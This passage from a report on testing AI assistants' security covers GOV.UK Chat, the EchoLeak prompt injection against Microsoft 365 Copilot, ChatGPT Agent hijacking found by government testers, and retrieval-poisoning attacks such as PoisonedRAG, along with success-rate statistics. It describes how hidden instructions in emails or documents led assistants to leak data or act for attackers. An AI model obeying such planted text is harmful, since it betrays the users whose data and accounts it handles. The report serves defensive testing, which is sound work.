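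The conversations are also private. The check for email addresses and card numbers will not detect a sentence about someone's illness or immigration status. GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, and clearing the history on a phone does not immediately delete the server copy. These conversations are the chatbot's nearest equivalent to Lilli's search histories, so one user must not be able to retrieve another user's conversations.

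The conventional part of the IT Health Check matters most here. GDS's *Support GOV.UK Chat* lists an API that the app uses, a web version where departments test the chatbot, and an administration site where staff can observe how people use it. Testers would need to call the API directly and try to open someone else's conversation, then try to reach the two websites without the right account.

Control over publishing matters for a similar reason. An attacker could try to change the chatbot's answers by taking over a department publisher's account and altering a page, which would then reach the index automatically. A publisher's mistake would reach the index the same way. GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) acknowledges that the chatbot "can only be as good as the content" that departments publish. A process audit could check who has publishing rights, whether departments remove them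 when staff leave, and who reviews changes to important pages.

### What GDS has not published

DSIT names the September 2025 checks but does not give their scope or detailed findings. It does not say whether the IT Health Check covered the API and the administration site, how long the testers had, or whether they could read the private prompts. It also does not say which weaknesses they found or which ones GDS fixed. Some secrecy is justified, since a list of unrepaired faults would help attackers. GDS could still publish the scope, the number of attempts and the number of serious findings without much risk.

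The most important gap is in testing against planted documents. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks* treats attacks by the user and instructions hidden in third-party content as separate threats that need separate threat models. The manipulation tests that GDS and DSIT have reported cover only attacks by users. They may have tested hidden instructions without reporting it, but the 508 attempts and the published jailbreak results don't show how the chatbot would respond to such instructions.

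GDS might reasonably consider this a low priority, because few outsiders can put text on GOV.UK. However, government pages sometimes reproduce outsiders' words, for instance in responses to a consultation. The filter may exclude many of these documents, but a simple retrieval-specific test could check the risk without publishing anything false on the real site. Testers could add a few altered pages to a copy of the index, ask ordinary questions and see whether the answers change. They could use the same copy to check that the filter removes personal data and that withdrawn guidance disappears.

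### What a new model would invalidate

GDS built the chatbot so that it could switch to better models as they appear, and has already switched more than once. The 2023 experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and GDS wrote in March 2026 that the latest version ran on Claude models. Gregory's remark about robustness therefore concerned a model that the chatbot no longer uses, and the problems that the red team found in 2024 also predate the move to Claude. Because GDS did not say which Claude models it used, an outsider cannot tell whether the jailbreak results from September 2025 still apply to the current chatbot.

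| Check | After a change of language model | After the chatbot can act for users |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak tests | Repeat them, using old attacks and new ones | Repeat them with harmful actions as the goal |
| Accuracy evaluation | Repeat it on the same questions | Also test whether each action was the one the user wanted |
| Conventional part of the IT Health Check | Mostly still valid | Extend it to every new connection and permission |
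| Filter for personal data | Still valid, since it runs before the model | Still useful, but it does not cover users' private records |
| Data protection impact assessment | Review it, especially if the supplier or place of processing changes | Redo it |
| Secure by Design | Update the record of risks | Rework it from a new threat model |

The guardrails are model calls too, so a model upgrade could improve the answers while making the jailbreak check worse, or the other way round. GDS can look for this with its own testing software, which *govuk-chat-evaluation* describes. The software runs one component at a time on a set of inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. Some evaluations use another language model as the judge, so GDS should keep the same judge when comparing an old version with a new one.

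If GDS replaced the embedding model, it would also need to repeat the accuracy tests, even if the model that writes the answers had not changed. The software would have to convert all 700,000 chunks again, and the retriever might then fetch different passages for the same question.

GDS should replay the old attacks and the accuracy questions after every upgrade, since this takes little effort. Replays only test known attacks, so GDS should also give a small red team a few days to adapt its methods to the new model. A complete IT Health Check each time would be excessive, because most of the effort would go into parts that hadn't changed.

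### What new abilities would change

GDS's *GOV.UK app*, part of the government's digital roadmap, sets March 2027 as the date for faster answers that appear on screen while the model is still generating them. The output check currently runs on the whole answer before the user sees any of it. Under the new design, a user could read an improper opening before the check had run on the rest. GDS acknowledges that it will have to redesign some guardrails. The old tests of the output check would then no longer apply, even if the model and documents stayed the same.

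The roadmap also includes "agentic loops", which would probably let the model choose its own follow-up searches. A planted passage could then influence those searches as well as the answer. If the chatbot still read only public guidance and could not take actions, the worst result would remain a wrong or improper answer. GDS would need to repeat the retrieval and jailbreak tests, but much of its data protection assessment would probably still apply.

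Carrying out transactions would be a much larger step. GDS is exploring how the chatbot might offer simple ones, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI service. It has also separately piloted an AI assistant that helps people aged 16 to 24 with their careers, including next steps such as applying for jobs. If GOV.UK Chat could fill in a benefit application, it would need the user's personal details and a way to send them to a department. A hidden instruction on a public page might then cause it to submit false details or disclose real ones. The lack of a published test for planted documents is a modest gap today but would then become a serious one. Links to the source pages would also protect users less, because users can check an answer before acting on it but may discover a wrong submission only afterwards.

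GDS is also working on ways to pass users to AI agents that other departments run. Those agents would have their own models, prompts and permissions, so a test of GOV.UK Chat alone would not cover them. GDS and the other department would have to test the connection together, including how much of the conversation passes between the two systems and whether either system can treat text from the other as instructions.

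## Microsoft 365 Copilot: retrieval over private mail and files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Unlike GOV.UK Chat, which answers from public pages, it answers from an organisation's own email, files and chats, so a retrieval fault can expose private material. Two such faults became public in 2025 and 2026. In the first, known as EchoLeak, an email from a stranger could make Copilot send an employee's data out of the organisation. In the second, Copilot summarised confidential emails that administrators had set it to exclude. A test designed for one fault would probably have missed the other.

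Copilot is a RAG system that searches Microsoft Graph, which gives it access to the organisation's data, and a vector index of the same material. Microsoft says the search returns only content the user already has permission to open. This should prevent the fault in the lettings agency's index, which had lost the permissions of the personnel folder. However, much of what employees can open was written by other people, and anyone who knows an employee's email address can add to it by sending them a message.

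### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found EchoLeak in January 2025 after spending about three months working out how Copilot operated. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) outlines the attack. The attacker sends an employee an innocent-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. Copilot reads the email along with the employee's other material, follows the instructions and gathers sensitive data, which then reaches the attacker. Copilot also hides where the instructions came from. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee does not have to click on anything.

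According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page from the company's research team, the attack could have leaked anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files or messages Copilot had fetched. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) identifies the attack as an example of his "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. He compares it to earlier attacks on a dozen other products, which sent out stolen data when the user clicked a link.

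Copilot's access controls could not have prevented this, because the employee had permission to open everything that Copilot fetched. The flaw let text from outside the organisation direct what Copilot did with text from inside it, which Aim Labs called an "LLM scope violation". *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the flaw, adds that the attack got past several of Microsoft's defences.

Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both ratings reflect an easy attack and a high potential loss of confidentiality. Microsoft's is higher because it also includes harm beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk to data integrity (public record reproduced in GCVE, 2025).

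There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real organisation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded its exploitation status as "none" three days after the flaw became public. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, though outsiders can't check Microsoft's logs. Many organisations were probably vulnerable, since Aim Labs reports that the default configuration put them at risk.

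Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. It attempted a first fix in April 2025 but found further problems around the flaw in May. Aim published its findings on 11 June, once the repair was complete. A tester who had replayed the original email after the April fix might have seen the attack fail and closed the case. A retest should therefore include reworded emails and other routes to the same harm.

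Customers could neither scan for this flaw nor patch it themselves, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and the public record lists no version number. A customer's red team might have discovered the flaw, but few customers would pay for three months of preparation. They could have afforded a much smaller test, in which a tester sends a harmless email from an outside account, asks Copilot about its subject, and looks for the email's text in the answer. If the text appeared, the test would have shown that strangers could put text in front of the model, though not that data could leave.

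### Confidential mail in Copilot's summaries

Administrators can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to emails and files, then set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps Copilot from using anything with that label. According to Microsoft, a labelled item may still appear in an answer's citations, but Copilot should not read its content.

In early 2026 the control failed for some emails. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that a code error let Copilot Chat process labelled messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. The fault was discovered on 21 January, and Microsoft tracked it as CW1226324. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed the fault to ITPro and said the company had deployed a configuration update to customers worldwide.

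Microsoft also said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". The first claim is plausible, because the affected emails were the user's own. The second is generous, because the policy had not done what administrators set it up to do. Such a policy is useful because people may open things they don't want an assistant to repeat. For example, a manager might ask for a summary of the week and paste it into a message to the whole office without noticing that it includes a sentence from a confidential draft.

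Inboxes were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, so a tester who had put a labelled email only in an inbox would have concluded that the control worked. Received emails could still have been exposed, because a sent reply often includes the message it answers. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* asked whether the error had always been there or came from a recent change. If a recent change caused it, even a thorough test at launch would have missed it.

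The two faults correspond to the two parts of a retrieval-specific test, the permission test and the planted-document test. A permission test can also cover documents that the user may open but the assistant may not use, so it could have found the label fault. It would have missed EchoLeak, because Copilot fetched only what the employee could open. A planted-document test could have found at least the first step of EchoLeak but would have missed the label fault, which involved no hostile text.

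### A permission test with two accounts

Suppose the lettings agency wants to test the permissions of its own assistant. The testers receive a manager's account and a clerk's account, and write four documents about invented events. Each document contains a unique code word, so the testers can identify the source if the word appears in a result.

| Marked document | Code word | Manager's account | Clerk's account |
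|---|---|---|---|
| Office rules, open to all staff | LINNET-07 | Should retrieve it | Should retrieve it |
| Personnel letter, open to managers | KESTREL-41 | Should retrieve it | Should never retrieve it |
| Redundancy plan, open to managers but labelled off limits to the assistant | PLOVER-88 | May see the title as a citation, but no content | Should see neither title nor content |
| Draft email in the clerk's own mailbox | DUNNOCK-19 | Should never retrieve it | Should retrieve it |

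The third document covers the kind of fault Copilot had in 2026, and the fourth is for checking that a senior account doesn't give access to everyone's mailbox. Testers should put copies of the labelled document in several places, including the inbox, sent mail, drafts and the shared drive.

They then write ten questions for each document and ask each question from both accounts, for a total of 80. For the personnel letter, one question might quote its title, another might ask who will be away in the spring, and a third might ask for a summary of recent staffing changes. They vary the wording because an unprotected letter might rank second for one question and twentieth for another, so they could easily miss the fault if they asked only one.

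The testers also need a trace, a record of the passages the search returned before the model wrote its answer, because testers who see only the chat window can miss a failure. Suppose the clerk asks the ten questions about the personnel letter and none of the answers mentions KESTREL-41, but the trace shows that the search returned the letter three times. The agency has failed the test, because under the OWASP rule a forbidden passage has crossed the boundary once the retriever returns it.

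The manager's results act as a control. If the manager's questions bring up the letter nine times out of ten, the testers know that the letter is in the index and that the questions can retrieve it. If the manager never gets it either, the clerk's clean result means very little, because the software may not have indexed the file yet.

Testers also have to know what each control should cover. Microsoft's label policy applies to emails sent on or after 1 January 2025 but not to calendar invitations, and it does not scan files that users upload directly into a prompt. A change to the policy can take four hours to reach Copilot. At first the policy protected only files stored in Microsoft's cloud. In 2026 Microsoft began extending it to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, according to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled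 files* (2026). If a labelled email from 2024 appears in a summary, Copilot is working as documented. The testers should still report it, because the customer may have assumed the policy covered all its mail.

### Filtering before retrieval

A builder can enforce permissions in the search itself, in the application after the search, or in the instructions to the model.

Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes the first approach in a system that its engineers built for a customer with highly sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. When the software indexed a file, it also stored the IDs of the users and groups allowed to open it. Each search then included the user's identity and returned only passages from files whose stored permissions covered that user. With this approach, a clerk cannot retrieve the personnel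 letter, however they word the question.

The engineers list filtering after retrieval as a mistake, because the application has already received the forbidden text and might write it to a log or an error message. Filtering this late can also make the answers worse. If the five closest passages all come from managers' files, the filter removes all five, and the clerk gets nothing even though the sixth passage, from the office rules, was useful.

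Instructions to the model are the weakest protection. If the system prompt told the assistant not to discuss personnel matters with clerks, the model would usually obey. But the personnel letter would still be in its context, and a clerk could rephrase the question until the model revealed some of the contents. A planted document could also instruct the model to ignore the rule. System prompt instructions may still be useful for tone, for instance to stop the assistant from volunteering a colleague's medical details to a manager who is allowed to see them but did not ask.

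Even a filter in the search can fail in ways that a short test would miss. Microsoft's instructions for Azure AI Search, a service that companies use to build their own assistants, require every chunk of a file to carry the list of people who may read it. Testers should therefore put a different code word at the start, middle and end of a long document, in case some chunks have lost the list. The service also reads at most 1,000 permission entries for each SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that the service may not enforce any beyond that. Microsoft also tells builders not to enable sensitivity label enforcement and permission filters together for now.

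### Revoked access and stale indexes

When an index stores its own copy of the permissions, that copy can be out of date. Microsoft's engineers acknowledge that, in their design, someone who has lost access in SharePoint may still see a document's content in the assistant until the software next processes the files. Their customer accepted a limited delay. An organisation with more sensitive files might process them more often, or have SharePoint trigger an update whenever a permission changes.

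Some permission changes do not reach the index even then. The May 2026 preview of Azure AI Search detects changes to the permissions of a single file that has its own access list, but not changes to a folder, library or site whose files inherit its permissions. The index keeps using the old permissions until an administrator starts a separate resynchronisation. The problem is easy to run into, because it is natural to remove someone from a whole folder when they change jobs.

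The lettings agency could test this in a day or two. A tester gives the clerk access to a marked file, waits for the next index update and confirms that the clerk can retrieve it. The tester then revokes the access and asks the same question immediately, an hour later and after the next scheduled update. The tester repeats these steps with a second marked file, but revokes access to its folder instead. If the index updates at 2 a.m. each day and the clerk loses access at 9 a.m., the first file could remain available for 17 hours and the second indefinitely.

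The exercise should measure the delay, which the agency can compare with the longest delay it will accept. Testers should repeat the exercise after deleting a file and after changing its label. They should also check the chat history, since an old answer may repeat text from a document that the user can no longer open.

Microsoft's documentation suggests that stale permissions are less of a risk for customers using Copilot itself, because Copilot applies the same access controls as the rest of Microsoft 365. Microsoft recommends that builders who need the full set of SharePoint permissions search SharePoint directly through Copilot's retrieval service instead of keeping a separate index. But some of Copilot's own settings take effect slowly. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes an option that hides a whole site from Copilot's search. On a site with more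 than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week.

That option originally made an exception for files the user had recently opened, edited or shared. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would remove the exception by the end of the month. The correct result of the same test could therefore differ between June and August, so testers should check the current documentation before they call an old test a pass or a failure.

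### Planted documents

A planted document has to do two things to succeed. The retriever must pick it from among the genuine documents, and the model must then let it change the answer. The probability of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, given retrieval)

Suppose testers add a false repairs policy to a copy of the agency's index and pose 100 questions that staff might ask about repairs. The retriever returns the false policy for 40 of them, and the model gives the false answer in 10 of those 40 cases. The attack's success rate is 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%.

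The attack might also succeed 10% of the time against a second assistant whose retriever returns the false policy for only 12.5% of questions, but whose model repeats it 80% of the time when it is retrieved. The second assistant is in a worse position because an attacker who learned to write documents that rank higher could raise the success rate towards 80%, compared with only about 25% on the first. The second assistant's owner needs to work on how the model treats conflicting documents, while the first's could gain more by keeping untrusted files out of the results.

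Reporting only the final rate hides this difference, so testers should record both figures. They can measure the second more directly by manually inserting the false policy into the search results for every question. They should also run the questions without the planted document, because a model's answers vary and some would be wrong anyway.

The questions need as much thought as the document. An attacker who knows that the agency asks "Who pays for boiler repairs?" every week can tailor a document to that question. An attacker who wants the assistant to favour one plumbing firm has to influence the answers to many questions without knowing their wording. *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that most published research assumes the first, easier case. It describes the second as more realistic, and finds few attacks and almost no defences designed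 for it.

### PoisonedRAG and its successors

PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2025, addresses both parts of the product, retrieval and answer generation. For each question, the attacker writes passages that the retriever is likely to select and that are meant to make the model give a chosen false answer. The attacker does not need to change the model or the user's question. In the black-box version, the attacker can neither read the retriever's parameters nor query it. In the white-box version, the attacker can read the parameters and use them to write passages that match the question more closely.

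*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks, including PoisonedRAG, under the same conditions. The tests used five public sets of questions with known answers, and a language model judged whether each reply contained the attacker's answer. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% to 91% of questions, depending on the set. The white-box version did about as well, so keeping the retriever secret would have done little to protect these systems.

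The researchers then expanded each document collection with more texts that gave the correct answer, first by a medium amount and then by a large one. The table compares black-box PoisonedRAG with a later attack called CRAG-AK, a version of CorruptRAG.

| Question set | PoisonedRAG: original | Medium expansion | Large expansion | CRAG-AK: original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
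| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% | 91% | 48% | 18% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 96% | 65% | 33% |

The extra genuine texts greatly weakened PoisonedRAG, partly by crowding its passages out of the search results. The benchmark scores retrieval separately on a scale from 0 to 1, and on Natural Questions PoisonedRAG's retrieval score fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19. CRAG-AK's score fell just as far, to 0.40 and then 0.17, yet it still succeeded much more often. Its advantage therefore came from what happened after retrieval, when the model had to choose between conflicting texts. (The paper's summary credits a sister method, CRAG-AS, with holding up best, but its own results show that CRAG-AS dropped to 14% on the medium expansion of Natural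 Questions.)

The retrieval score also reflects how many of the planted texts the system retrieved, so it differs slightly from the first probability in the formula. It is still enough to tell which part of an attack is failing.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding more correct texts as a simple defence. This may suit an encyclopedia, but it is harder for a private collection, where one document often settles the question. The lettings agency has a single lease for each flat, so a forged amendment would compete with that lease alone. The results for the original collections are probably a better guide here than those for the expanded ones. Adding copies of the lease to the index would also create more permissions to keep up to date.

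The targeted attacks in the benchmark all assume that the attacker knows the question, so the published rates are too pessimistic for many real systems. The attacks also worked less well in multi-turn conversations and in designs where the system decides whether to search, but they remained effective against agents that use retrieval.

The seven defences in the benchmark gave only limited protection. Those that tried to detect planted texts had almost no effect on most attacks. Changes to the prompt or the retrieval procedure helped against attacks that make the assistant refuse to answer, but not much against attacks that make it give false answers. A combination of methods did best, though it still stopped only some of the attacks. Buyers should therefore be sceptical if a vendor reports a high detection rate for a poisoned-document filter but hasn't tested it against attackers who adapt.

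By 2026, researchers had produced attacks that are harder to spot. Xu and colleagues describe two methods, CorruptRAG and AuthChain, that can work with one coherent document, which weakens any defence that looks for clusters of odd passages. Blocker uses a single document, with no explicit instruction, to make an assistant refuse to answer. Other attacks hide text in common file formats so that it appears only when software converts the file for indexing. Planting a false policy in a plain text file would not test for this, so the planted documents should include PDFs, spreadsheets and any other formats the connectors accept.

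Research on defence lags behind research on attacks. Of the 43 publications that *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* analyses, 31 concentrate on attacks and nine on defences. The paper finds that threats are concentrated where documents enter the system, whereas Xu and colleagues find that most defences are near the end of the pipeline, after the harmful text has arrived. Organisations can correct some of this imbalance without new research by deciding whose documents to index.

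### What retrieval tests miss

A planted document normally enters by a route the builder intended, such as an email or an upload form. An attacker who can write to the database, as was apparently possible with Lilli, does not need that route. If the system stores permissions in the index, the attacker might also add themselves to the list of people allowed to read a file. The filter, working as designed, would then return the file to them. An exposure review should examine who can write to the index and whether any web flaw lets outsiders do so.

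Retrieval tests also tend to check only the answer. In EchoLeak the serious harm was the leak of private data, and the answer on the employee's screen might have looked ordinary, so comparing answers with and without the planted email could have missed the attack. A red team trying to steal data would also watch the assistant's outgoing connections and look for a way to send information out. The chance that a successful manipulation leads to a leak adds a third factor to the formula. If half of the successful manipulations at the agency also led to a leak, the overall rate would be 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50, or 5%. Blocking the way out would reduce that rate to zero even if the model remained just as easy to manipulate.

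Finally, a test can show that an outsider's document changes answers, but not who should be able to add documents. With email, anyone usually can. A new Microsoft policy lets customers stop Copilot from using mail from external or untrusted domains, according to itelio's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), which reproduces a Microsoft notice to administrators. The policy is off by default. It entered preview in June 2026, and Microsoft plans to make it generally available in early 2027.

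Turning it on would block the route EchoLeak used, but it would also hide outside messages from the assistant, including those from the lettings agency's tenants and contractors, which are much of what the staff want summarised. The agency might reasonably keep those messages available and restrict what the assistant can do after reading them. Someone should record that decision and review it when the assistant gains a new tool. A process audit can check that this happened, and who can add files to the shared folders.

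The agency's personnel letter shows why a private RAG system needs more than a retrieval test. That test may show that no clerk can obtain the letter by asking for it. An exposure review might still find that anyone can download it from the database's administration page. Even if that page is closed, a red team could email a manager and try to extract the letter through the manager's assistant, which has permission to read it.

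## ChatGPT Agent: software flaws joined to prompt injection

An assistant that can operate a web browser exposes more to attackers than one that only reads mail and files. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, works on a remote computer and can visit websites, including ones the user has signed in to. That month, a US government team found a way to take over a user's session by combining prompt injection with ordinary software flaws that the team had first dismissed as harmless.

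### What the two institutes tested

The team came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. AISI, its British counterpart, tested the same product for a different risk. Almost everything public about the two efforts comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and a notice from AISI mainly refer readers to the companies' posts.

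CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. The team included specialists in cybersecurity and agent security, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for weaknesses. It found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used to control the computer systems the agent could access in a session and to impersonate the user on other websites the user had signed in to.

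At first CAISI thought nobody could exploit the flaws because the product's other security measures would prevent it. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with agent hijacking. The combined attack got past those measures and worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the early dismissal of the flaws to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI says CAISI's own testers made that judgement. The difference matters to anyone who buys security work because, if OpenAI is right, even the specialists who found the flaws underrated them.

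OpenAI does not say how many attempts the 50% success rate is based on. If CAISI succeeded in 10 attempts out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Ordinary software flaws tend to work the same way each time, so the failed attempts probably failed mostly at the hijacking step. The quick repair may have left the agent as easy to hijack as before, because blocking any one step is enough to stop the whole attack.

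In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers had much more access than an outsider would. They could study prototype safeguards and internal policies, use versions of the models with some protections removed, and read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

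Some of those reports described faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI credits end-to-end testing with finding these faults. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to beat the whole set of safeguards, and its attempts set off so many moderation flags that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding.

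### Harmless separately, serious together

Suppose the lettings agency gives its assistant a browser so it can book contractors through an online repairs system. The agency hires a web tester and a prompt injection tester, who work separately.

The web tester finds that the repairs system lets signed-in staff change a contractor's bank account without re-entering their password. Only staff can reach the page, so the tester rates the fault low. A second tester finds that text in an invoice can make the assistant open any page of the repairs system and fill in a form. This tester tries it on the booking form, where the worst result is an unwanted appointment, and also rates the fault low. Both ratings are reasonable, but a dishonest contractor could use the second fault to exploit the first and redirect the agency's payments.

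The agency could catch this by asking each tester to record what an attacker needs to use a fault and what the attacker gains. To use the web fault, an attacker needs a signed-in member of staff, and the injection gives an outsider the use of a signed-in assistant. Someone who reads both reports can match the entries, though only a test of the whole route will show whether it works.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this matching. The tool reads an agent's code and settings, maps how the parts connect, and marks possible weaknesses and existing defences on the map. It then looks for paths from a point outsiders can reach to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. For each path, a language model writes a test that can span five turns of conversation. The tool reports a vulnerability only if the running agent does something it should not, and security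 experts review the findings.

One example comes from Aider, a coding agent. In Aider, one model can plan a change and pass the plan to a second model, which edits the files. The code turns off a check on the plan before the second model receives it. This matters mainly because the planning model also reads project files, which an outsider may have written, so someone other than the user could influence the plan.

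Across five popular coding agents, the tool flagged 535 components as possibly weak, derived 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. The number of flagged components was a poor guide to the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. Goose had 303 flagged components and 12 confirmed vulnerabilities, while Roo-Code had 31 and 10.

Lv and colleagues also compared their tool with a static audit, which reads code without running it, and with a fuzzer, which sends the agent many generated inputs.

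| Agent tested | Fuzzer | Static audit | Path-based tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

These are counts of confirmed vulnerabilities. The comparison covers only two agents, and the researchers built the tool that performed better. The fuzzer also looks only for faults that a single prompt can trigger. Not all the confirmed vulnerabilities involve combinations of weaknesses. The paths through Cline and MetaGPT contained barely more than one weakness on average, so the benefit there came from following a single weakness through to its effect. Still, the Langflow results show a problem with the static audit, which reported things like dummy passwords in test files. These look dangerous in the code but do no harm when the agent runs.

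A single end-to-end test follows only the routes its testers think of, and separate specialists may each go deeper in their own area. But the ChatGPT Agent case shows that a product can be unsafe even when two separate reviews each report only minor findings.

### What repeated attempts can show

An attacker can usually try more than once. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

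1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For CAISI's attack, *p* was about 0.5, so three attempts would have had an 87.5% chance of at least one success. An attack that works once in 200 tries has a 39% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 92% chance within 500.

Testers often face the reverse problem of estimating how high *p* could still be when every attempt has failed. The usual answer is the 95% upper bound, the value of *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. It is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small. The bound is about 5% after 60 failures and about 1% after 300. The approximation is less accurate for very small tests, giving 30% after ten failures when the exact figure is 26%.

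If the true success rate equaled the bound, an attacker who made as many attempts as the testers did would have a 95% chance of getting in. To draw useful conclusions about an attacker who can try 1,000 times, testers need to make far more than 1,000 attempts or have a way to stop the attacker sooner.

Blocking an attacker can be very effective, but only when the operator can recognise the attempts. If an attack works 2% of the time and the operator blocks the account after ten attempts, the attacker has about an 18% chance of success. An attacker who puts one instruction on a public web page may not need to try again, because each agent that reads the page gives the attack another chance to work. If 5,000 agents read it and the instruction works 0.2% of the time, it will hijack about ten of them.

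The bound also applies only to the setting the testers used. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. That would put the upper bound at 1.5%. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time.

### The January 2025 experiment

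CAISI had already shown how much a result depends on the attacks testers choose. Its *Technical Blog* describes a January 2025 experiment with agents that ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model did well against the attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which agents handle email, travel, chat and banking. The strongest of those attacks worked 11% of the time.

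Testers from CAISI and AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, so the attacks could not succeed merely by fitting the examples. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces, which the testers had not designed them for.

A statistical bound would not have predicted this. Even a million replays of the old attacks would only have measured their success rate more precisely. The formulas assume that *p* stays fixed and that each attempt is a fresh draw from the same set, but an attacker who learns from each failure violates both assumptions.

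CAISI also examined five attack tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but both the success rate and the harm varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious script was both easy to achieve and very damaging, so it deserved more attention than the average alone would justify.

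When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%, whereas the formula predicts almost 100%. There is a similar gap in the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and in VentureBeat's figure for Opus 4.6.

| Test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Testers observed |
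|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that the scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the others. The average success rate is 5%, from which the formula predicts at least one success within 100 attempts in 99% of scenarios, but the attacker would succeed in only about half of them. Repeating a fixed attack therefore tends to achieve less than the formula predicts, while an attacker who adapts may achieve much more. A report should give the success rate for each scenario as well as the average.

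### Results from 2026

By 2026 the strongest models resisted hijacking much better, but participants in a large public competition still hijacked every model tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in scenarios where agents used tools, wrote code or operated a screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

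These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The concealment rule also lowers the rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attacks also passed the check on its reply. The higher figure is more relevant to an organisation whose agent runs overnight with nobody reading the replies.

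On the other hand, participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while real attackers usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

For every model, successes increased roughly in line with the number of attempts, and there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Skill also mattered. One participant wrote a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A buyer who compares testing firms by the number of attempts they offer could easily miss that kind of ability.

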